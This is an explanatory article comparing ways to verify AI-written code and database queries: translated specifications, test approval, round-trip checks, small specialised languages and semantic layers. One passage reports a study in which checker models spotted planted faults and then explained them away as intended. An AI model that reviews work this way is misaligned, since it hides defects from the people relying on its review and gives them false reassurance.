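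Even a perfect translation can leave some faults hidden from readers. The text can record which library function the program calls and with what inputs, but readers need to know the library to judge whether that call does the job. For example, "install numpy with pip" accurately describes the faulty Ansible program but gives the reader no reason to object to it. Most of the bugs that readers could not see in the text came from misuse of libraries and other details of Python, and the system leaves such bugs to the automatic checks in step 6.

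### How much did the translated text help?

The main test used 1,140 general programming tasks and 30 tasks based on finance papers. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, 28.7 to 73.2 per cent of programs were correct before the review, and 65.4 to 93.5 per cent were correct after it.

In this test, a language model with access to the correct program answered the questions in place of a user. The researchers allowed it to answer only what it was asked, and people rated its answers about as accurate as those of human users. But the simulation left out users' fatigue and their uncertainty about what they want. In tests of STEPS, the database tool with editable explanations, a simulated user did better than real people.

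User fatigue could matter a great deal. The system asked an average of 8.79 questions per general task and 86.07 per finance task with GPT-5.4, compared with 2.87 and 11.63 with DeepSeek. Between 55 and 66 per cent of the questions led to a change in the code, which is a good rate, but a user with a finance task would still have had to answer more than 30 questions with GPT-5.4 about lines that needed no change.

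The questions also determine which parts of the text people read. Even if the rules translate every line faithfully, the user will probably never look at a faulty line that the model doesn't flag. On a set of hard tasks with GPT-5.4, removing the links between the request and the text cut the share of correct programs from 91.9 to 72.3 per cent. So the benefit depends heavily on directing attention to the right line, which relies on a model's judgement.

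Yuan and colleagues compared their system with three other ways of involving the user:

| Method | What the user does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ClarifyGPT | Answers questions before the model writes the code | Mistakes that the model makes while writing the code |
| PInG | Reviews and edits comments on the code | Details that the comments leave out |
| TiCoder | Judges whether tests have the right result | Behaviour that no test covers |

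With both models, the translated text led to more correct programs on the general programming tasks than any of these. Part of the advantage may come from asking for more information. ClarifyGPT asked at most 0.164 questions per line of code, while the new system asked up to 0.264, and a simulated user who had the solution answered each question. TiCoder's simulated user could say only whether a test should pass.

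The main human study had eight participants, four of them professional programmers and four with little programming experience. For each of eight tasks, one person from each group tried each method, which gives 16 attempts per method. Participants rated the translated text highest for finding problems and understanding the code. It slowed them down on short programs, but on longer ones it offered one of the best combinations of accuracy and speed.

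Their final success rate was lower than that of the simulated users with the same model, partly because the researchers chose only tasks that the model had failed at first. For the same reason, the study could not show whether the questions lead people to spoil correct programs. It also could not show whether the text is easier to check than the code it came from, because nobody reviewed the plain code.

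### Judging tests instead of text

TiCoder checks code against the user's judgement by running the code. If a user confirms that a certain input should give a certain output, the computer can test whether each candidate program produces it. This test shows whether a program meets the user's expectation for that input, but it does not guarantee anything about other inputs.

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment behind the rise from 40 to 84 per cent in correct judgements. It had 15 participants, most of them from universities, who each did three tasks. In each task, the participant had to find the one correct program among five. The correct program came from the benchmark, and a model had written the four faulty ones.

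In the basic version, people saw all five programs. In another, they first decided whether each of two tests should pass, and TiCoder removed the programs that did not match their answers. In a third, they saw only each test's input and supplied the output themselves.

| Version | Correct judgements | Average time | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 40% | 328 s | 45 |
| Approve or reject tests | 84% | 284 s | 28 |
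| Supply the outputs | 64% | 254 s | 30 |

Both versions with tests significantly reduced mental effort, but only one produced a statistically significant increase in correct judgements, to 84 per cent. Some of that increase arose because people who answered correctly had three or four programs left to choose from instead of five. But this raised the chance of a correct random guess only from a fifth to between a quarter and a third, which is far too little to explain the result. The tests also gave people something definite to think about. Without them, some participants ran only the programs that looked promising, or ran none at all.

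One task shows why approving an answer was easier than supplying one. The program had to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, that number is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3, the first number skipped within the list.

If the model had proposed 3, some of those people would probably have approved it. TiCoder would then have removed the correct program, because it removes every program that conflicts with the user's answers. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting people skip a test when they are unsure.

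In a larger test of TiCoder, the share of tasks that models solved rose by an average of about 46 percentage points within five questions. The answers again came from the correct program rather than a real user, so every answer was right.

### When two models agree

All of these methods take up a person's time. A second model could do the checking instead, and *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways to do this for database queries.

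In the first, called round-trip critique, a model translates the SQL back into a question, and a model judges whether this question means the same as the original. For example, the shop's query for what German customers spent in 2025 left out the year. A model would translate it back as "How much did German customers spend?", and the missing year would be obvious.

The other method is to invent a small database, work out from the question what the answer should be, and compare that answer with the query's result. If the database included an order from 2024, the faulty query would return a total that is too large.

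Together, these checks flagged 64 per cent of the errors made by one of the best query generators, but missed the rest. A system can withhold an answer when a check flags it, so that the user knows something may be wrong.

The checks also found problems in the answer keys. More than two thirds of the generator's apparent failures were flaws in the benchmark. *SpotIt* (2025) uses formal methods to search for databases where a generated query and the reference query give different results. It also traced many disagreements to wrong reference queries or ambiguous questions. Even a reference query written by a human expert may rest on a misreading.

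Alrashed and colleagues check the query with a fresh copy of the model, without access to the generator's reasoning, so that the checker doesn't inherit it. This does not remove misreadings that come from the wording of the request.

A request to remove duplicates from a list is ambiguous, because it can mean keeping one copy of each repeated item or removing repeated items entirely. Suppose a user wants them removed entirely, but models keep one copy 90 per cent of the time (an invented figure). The generator will then misread the request in 90 per cent of cases. A fresh checker will independently make the same mistake in 90 per cent of those, so the two will agree on the wrong program in 81 per cent of cases. Their agreement is good evidence that the reading is common, but weak evidence of what this user meant.

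Using a different company's model may not help either. In the Astrogator experiment, six models from six different developers all misinterpreted the request to copy a file as a request to copy it from the controller, so a vote among them would not have caught the error.

TiCoder has the same weakness in how it selects tests to show the user. It ranks tests higher when they split the candidate programs more evenly between pass and fail, scoring each test by dividing the smaller group by the larger. If two programs pass a test and three fail, the score is 2/3. If all five pass or all five fail, the score is 0. When every candidate contains the same misreading, every test scores 0, so the ranking does not favor the test that would reveal it.

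The code can also mislead the checker. In the FlowCheck experiment, models often found a planted fault and then explained it away. A shopping page failed to save a favourite item for one class of customer, and a model dismissed the fault because the page, as written, never put anyone in that class. In another case, a limit on quantities applied to only one product, and a model called this "likely intentional". More detailed instructions made the models read the code more thoroughly, but also made them more likely to justify the faults they found.

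Asking a model to write formal checks doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* had models add checks to correct programs. The best of the three base models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 0.63 out of 1 for writing checks that correct programs pass, but only 0.26 for writing checks that faulty versions fail. In the clinic's program, for example, a check that the number of bookings is at least zero would always pass, so a user who sees it pass may feel reassured for no reason.

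A fixed tool can sometimes flag an assumption that no model would. Astrogator accepted the programs that copied the file from the controller, but it also recorded that they relied on a file there. It could record this because it compares the program with the query instead of assessing whether the program looks sensible. A user who saw "this program takes the file from the controller" could have rejected all 49 programs without reading any Ansible.

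## When is direct code generation the better choice?

A fixed compiler keeps code faithful to a specification, but it can handle only the requests that its specification language can express. Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026), in *Metadata-Driven AI*, show the trade-off with a public table of 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting wildlife. The user wants the five species that caused the most damage in total, with the number of strikes for each. A language model that sees only a description of the table can write either a short JavaScript program or a declarative "formula", which a function written by the developers then carries out. In simplified notation, the formula is:

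```
group by:  Wildlife Species
measures:  strikes = count,  cost = sum of "Cost Total $"
order by:  cost
limit:     5
```

The formula is easier to scan than the program, but it omits two choices that the program shows. The program sorts from the highest cost down, while the formula gives no direction. If the developers' function sorted upwards by default, it would return the five species with the lowest costs. The program also counts an empty cost as zero, which doesn't affect a total but would change an average. Four strikes with costs of 100, 300 and two blanks average 100 if blanks count as zero, and 200 if the function skips them.

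### Requests that do not fit the fields

The user might next ask which species was involved in the most clusters of strikes, meaning three or more at one airport within a week. A language that can only filter, group and add up cannot express this question, because answering it requires comparing each report with others close to it in time. The designer can refuse the request, extend the language or embed code.

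Refusing a question avoids misleading the user but leaves the question unanswered. dbt Labs sells a semantic layer, a shared set of business definitions that queries must use. Its *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* reports that this product scores 0 per cent on questions that need joins it cannot express, whichever model writes the query. A vendor has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness. Answering a slightly different question would be worse than refusing. If the system just counted strikes by species and airport, the user would get a plausible table that ignored the one-week limit.

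Extending the language could add a line like this:

```
cluster:  same airport, within 7 days, at least 3 strikes
```

The line is readable, but a developer has to write and test the function behind it, and decide whether six strikes over ten days count as one cluster or two. Gathani and colleagues had to extend their what-if language to fit their own benchmark questions. After enough additions like these, a small language becomes large and remains unfamiliar to anyone outside the company.

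Embedding code handles any request:

```
group by:  Wildlife Species
cluster:   custom function (34 lines of JavaScript)
```

The user can still check the grouping, but the part most likely to be wrong is now in the 34 lines. The diagrams in WaitGPT similarly left out the details of a calculation when they labelled it only as a "lambda function".

Pawlak and colleagues recommend declarative formulas for routine questions and programs where users need flexibility. Their assistant for city dashboards needs only a declarative formula, because it just chooses an indicator and a chart type. Their application for reading bank statements needs a program, because every bank has its own layout. The declarative form is also safer to run, because the computer never executes anything the model wrote. But the researchers did not test whether users find more mistakes in one form than in the other.

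Coverage also affects performance. In *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on scientific images and data, general coding agents beat most specialised ones by a wide margin. The exception was a set of biological imaging tasks, where an agent with ready-made tools for the operations required beat Claude Code and Codex and used far fewer tokens (the units of text that models process). Agents that relied on such tools could fail when a task needed operations the tools didn't provide.

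### Can models write a language they have rarely seen?

Language models learn from public code, and a company's own small language has none. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) measured the effect of having little public code, using two recent general-purpose languages, Gleam and MoonBit. GitHub had about 21.5 million public projects in Python, but 2,900 in Gleam and 400 in MoonBit. Four models solved 59 to 89 per cent of 227 hard problems in Python and Java, but at most 1 per cent of the same problems in Gleam and MoonBit. Further training raised the score to about 15 per cent, and helped more than documentation and worked examples.

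Joshi (2026), in *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs*, argues that a small language can make models more reliable. A general-purpose language offers many ways to do the same thing, and each gives the model a chance to make a mistake. A small language removes most of these choices, so a model can learn to use it from a few examples. It also usually comes with a validator, a program that rejects malformed text and reports the error in the subject's own terms, so an agent can correct its mistakes without human help.

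Joshi's main example is a test of a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. Bob writes a value through a server whose clock runs fast, and Alice then writes another through a server with a slower clock. The database keeps the write with the latest time stamp, so a reader wrongly sees Bob's value. In ordinary Java, the test also has to convert text to bytes and advance a simulated clock after each operation. In Joshi's language, the central part is roughly this:

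```
client(BOB).writes(KEY, "B")
client(ALICE).writes(KEY, "A")
client(READER).reads(KEY), expecting "B"
```

A reviewer can read this as a description of the experiment. However, Joshi's evidence is personal experience, and many of the small languages that models handle well, such as SQL, are common in their training data. Joshi notes that we don't yet know how smaller models would cope with a truly new language.

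Al Mazrouei (2025), in *Anka*, tested a new one. Anka is a language for data pipelines that allows one way to write each operation and requires a name for every intermediate result:

```
STEP keep_large:
    FILTER orders WHERE amount > 100 INTO large_orders
STEP add_up:
    AGGREGATE large_orders COMPUTE SUM(amount) AS spending INTO result
```

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, learned Anka from a guide of about 100 lines. It solved all ten multi-step tasks in Anka and six of ten in Python, where it often lost earlier data by reusing a variable name. On ten "hard" tasks with complicated conditions, it scored 100 per cent in Python and 90 in Anka. Overall, it scored 95.8 per cent in Anka and 91.2 in Python. The paper describes 100 tasks, but these averages match only the 80 in the categories it reports, and leave out 20 that Al Mazrouei designed to trigger common errors. The result supports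 Joshi's argument for simple pipelines, though it comes from the language's own designer and from models that are now old.

Results for validators were less encouraging in a broader test, *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), in which seven models wrote programs in 18 specialised languages without examples. On average, the languages' own tools accepted 31.4 per cent of the programs, but only 11.6 per cent of all programs did the task, so nearly two thirds of the accepted programs were wrong. Fewer than 1 per cent were right in an XML-based notation for robot behaviour, even though XML is a very familiar format. A program could be valid and still put the robot's actions in the wrong arrangement.

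The benchmark included no frontier models, and several of its languages, such as the chip-design language Verilog, are far larger than anything Joshi has in mind. But it shows that the choice of language matters, since differences between languages accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in correct answers and differences between models for 8 per cent.

Stronger agents have largely overcome unfamiliar syntax when they can run the code they write. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on deliberately strange languages such as Brainfuck, which has only eight single-character commands. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but GPT-5.4 solved at most 6 per cent in Brainfuck, even with a few rounds of feedback. Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) let agents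 run programs without limit, and GPT-5.4 solved 79 of the 80 problems in Brainfuck.

The agent did this by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers prohibited that approach, its score fell to 29. Weaker agents scored near the bottom even with the workspace. So unfamiliar syntax is no longer a good reason for a company with a strong agent to avoid a small language. But these problems had clear answers and tests to confirm them, which what-if questions lack. Most of the faulty what-if specifications were valid text with the wrong meaning.

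A company can also get part of the benefit without a new language. Joshi points out that a library of well-named functions gives a model a vocabulary within ordinary code. In *Toward Programming Languages for Reasoning*, Marron (2024) instead proposes simplifying the general-purpose language. Marron's language, Bosque, removes or restricts features that make code hard for people and tools to reason about, such as data that changes while a program runs.

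### Who checks the definitions?

A specification is short because other people have already made some of the choices. The line `outcome: profit` depends on a definition of profit that sits in the compiler or in a semantic layer. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) includes definitions like this one (simplified):

```
name:         orderedRevenue
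description:  ordered revenue
expr:         ORDERED_REVENUE
```

The model reads the description, and the software uses the database column in the last line. If that column includes orders that customers later cancelled, every answer about revenue will include them too, and the user won't be able to tell from their specification.

The advantage of a shared definition is that one accountant can check it for everyone. Suppose a company's staff ask 2,000 questions a year about profit (all figures are invented). If a model chooses a definition afresh each time and gets it wrong in 5 per cent of cases, about 100 answers will be wrong. If the model instead always uses the accountant's approved definition, which has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong answers is 20, but the actual number will be either zero or 2,000.

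A mistake in a shared definition is also harder to notice, because all the reports agree. If the model picked different definitions for different reports, two managers might see different profits and ask why. Once somebody finds the shared mistake, however, a single correction fixes every later answer.

Vendors report large gains from semantic layers. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026), whose code comes from the vendor Cube, found that a short document of definitions raised three models' accuracy by 17 to 23 percentage points, to about 68 per cent. Because of the vendor's involvement, this result is better treated as a reason to run independent tests than as a reliable figure.

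*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) comes from outside the industry that sells these products, although it tests Pillai's own system. Pillai is an architect at Cox Automotive, and the main benchmark has 100 questions about invented car dealerships. A model with exact definitions in its instructions, but no access rules, returned data that the user had no right to see on 35 to 47 per cent of questions. The full system supplied the access rules, checked every query against them and sent faulty ones back. It had no violations with any of the four models tested, but used about five times as many tokens as direct generation.

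The checks worked for rules that software can test, such as "include only active dealers". They could not reliably make a model recognise when a term, such as customer lifetime value, had no approved company definition, or when to ask the user what a request meant. Even the strongest model sometimes got these judgements wrong.

Definitions can also become wrong after an expert has approved them. Pawlak and colleagues store each formula and run it again on new data. If someone renames a column, the software detects the change and stops. But if next year's file gives damage in thousands of dollars, the formula still runs and returns totals a thousand times too small. Comparing the files' ranges would reveal this change, since the highest cost would drop from about 7 million to about 7,000, but not that a status code's meaning had changed. Bad formulas in a shared collection can also spread,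 because the model uses stored formulas as examples when it writes new ones.

Direct generation has an advantage when the same calculation is repeated on a new file each year, because a model that looks at each file may notice that the units have changed. But the model may also change something else in the calculation, so this year's figure may not be comparable with last year's.

### Do better models make the layer unnecessary?

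Researchers have built many specialised systems to guide models through data analysis, but better models are making much of this guidance obsolete. *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compared such systems with general coding agents on two benchmarks. With o3, a model from early 2025, the specialised system did better on one benchmark. With GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026, the coding agent was clearly ahead on both. On the benchmark where steps were counted, it needed about a quarter as many per question as it had with o3. The size of the lead is uncertain because one specialised system's full code is not public, and the comparison used a partial reconstruction.

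These systems were meant to make up for the models' weaknesses. An intermediate representation that lets a person check an answer has a different purpose, and its value depends on which mistakes models still make. According to Patel and colleagues, more than 60 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining failures came from misunderstanding the task, choosing the wrong data or measure, or matching records wrongly. *AgenticDataBench* (2026) found that the largest share of failures occurred in the analysis itself, including validation, summaries and statistics. These findings are compatible because the first classifies failures by cause and the second by stage, and a misread question can lead to a wrong statistic.

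Patel and colleagues conclude that agents mainly need knowledge about each company's data, which no model can learn in training. Their own experiment only partly supports this. They had GPT-5.6 Sol study 12 of its earlier attempts and write a page of advice, which raised its accuracy on 42 other questions by 19 percentage points, or about eight questions. But they told it not to mention particular datasets, so the page contained general rules, such as checking for ties at the cut-off of a ranking. When the model instead wrote a long guide to the databases, its accuracy fell slightly. A better model might follow the general rules without being told, and so avoid some of these failures.

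A model can avoid some of the remaining mistakes by looking up facts, such as that a database stores citizenship as "France" or what the company's tax rate is. But it can't find out whether a manager wants profit before or after tax, or expects customers to respond to extra marketing, unless someone has written that down or the model asks. More capable models therefore need shorter specifications, but those specifications must still cover the questions only the user can answer.

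A complete specification that the user must read every time is also harder to justify when the model is rarely wrong. If 3 per cent of outputs are wrong and the specification raises the user's chance of noticing an error from 20 to 70 per cent, the user catches 1.5 more errors per 100 outputs. But if the specification misrepresents the code in 2 per cent of cases, it adds 2 errors per 100, which is more than the extra errors caught. A strong model that writes the code directly and asks one good question about tax might serve the manager better than either.

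### Checking without reading

Some results are easy to check without reading a specification or any code. Pawlak and colleagues describe a wealth-management firm that has to copy clients' holdings from bank statements into its own records. A model writes a program for each bank's layout from one sample statement, and the program handles every later statement from that bank. One sample line lists 1,250 units, a price of 102.35 and a value of 127,937.50. Software multiplies the number of units by the price and compares the result with the listed value. If the program had read the number of units, printed as "1 250", as 1, the result would be 102.35 and the software would flag the line.

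A person also checks that each account's holdings add up to the total printed on the statement, which exposes a missing line. These checks don't require reading the program, and they are possible because a bank statement contains the same information more than once. They would miss two errors that cancelled out, or a holding with the right value and the wrong name, and the paper does not measure how many errors they miss.

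A what-if question has no printed total, but the analyst may know the answer to a simpler version. In the profit example, a marketing rise of 0 per cent should give the current US profit of 100. The program that includes both regions would return 170, and the program that treats "by" as "to" would set the budget to zero and return 200. This one test catches both mistakes, and the analyst only has to read a number. But it misses the ambiguity in "nothing else changed", because no extra marketing means no extra sales, so the program returns 100 whichever assumption about customers it uses.

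People can judge such examples very well, and no study of a declarative layer has yet reported an improvement as large as TiCoder's.

Independent reruns take more computing but less of the user's time. Suppose five fresh agents answer the profit question and return 85, 115, 85, 85 and 115. The analyst learns that the answer is in doubt without opening any code. A majority vote would not show which answer is right, because models often misread a question in the same way. The analyst has to find out what the agents did differently, and reading a short list of each agent's assumptions would be faster than reading five programs.

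### Which route suits which task?

| | Favours a layer | Favours direct generation |
|---|---|---|
| **Repetition** | Many people ask similar questions | The question comes up once |
| **Domain** | A few fields cover nearly every request | Requests keep needing something new |
| **Silent errors** | They are costly, and the result gives no sign of them | They are cheap, or simple tests reveal them |
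| **Reader** | Knows the business but not code | Can read and test code |

An intermediate language takes time to build and maintain, so it saves time overall only if it is used often. If that work takes 200 hours and the language saves ten minutes of checking per analysis (invented figures), it recovers that time after 1,200 analyses. Repeated work does not by itself require a declarative layer, though. Pawlak and colleagues reduce model use by keeping a program and running it again, which works equally well with ordinary code. For example, a company can pay an expert to check a JavaScript program once and then run it for years.

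These conditions often conflict. Payroll is repetitive and its errors are costly, which favours an intermediate representation, but its specification might be as long as its code, so a programmer with a good set of tests may be the better safeguard. There is no time to design a language for a one-off, high-stakes question, such as whether to buy another company. The buyer could have one agent write the analysis directly, have a second analyst work independently, and ask both to list their assumptions plainly.

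The hardest case is when someone who cannot read code has an unusual, high-stakes question whose answer is difficult to test. No existing set of fields will fit the question, and the person cannot judge a directly generated program, so they need a colleague who can read the code.
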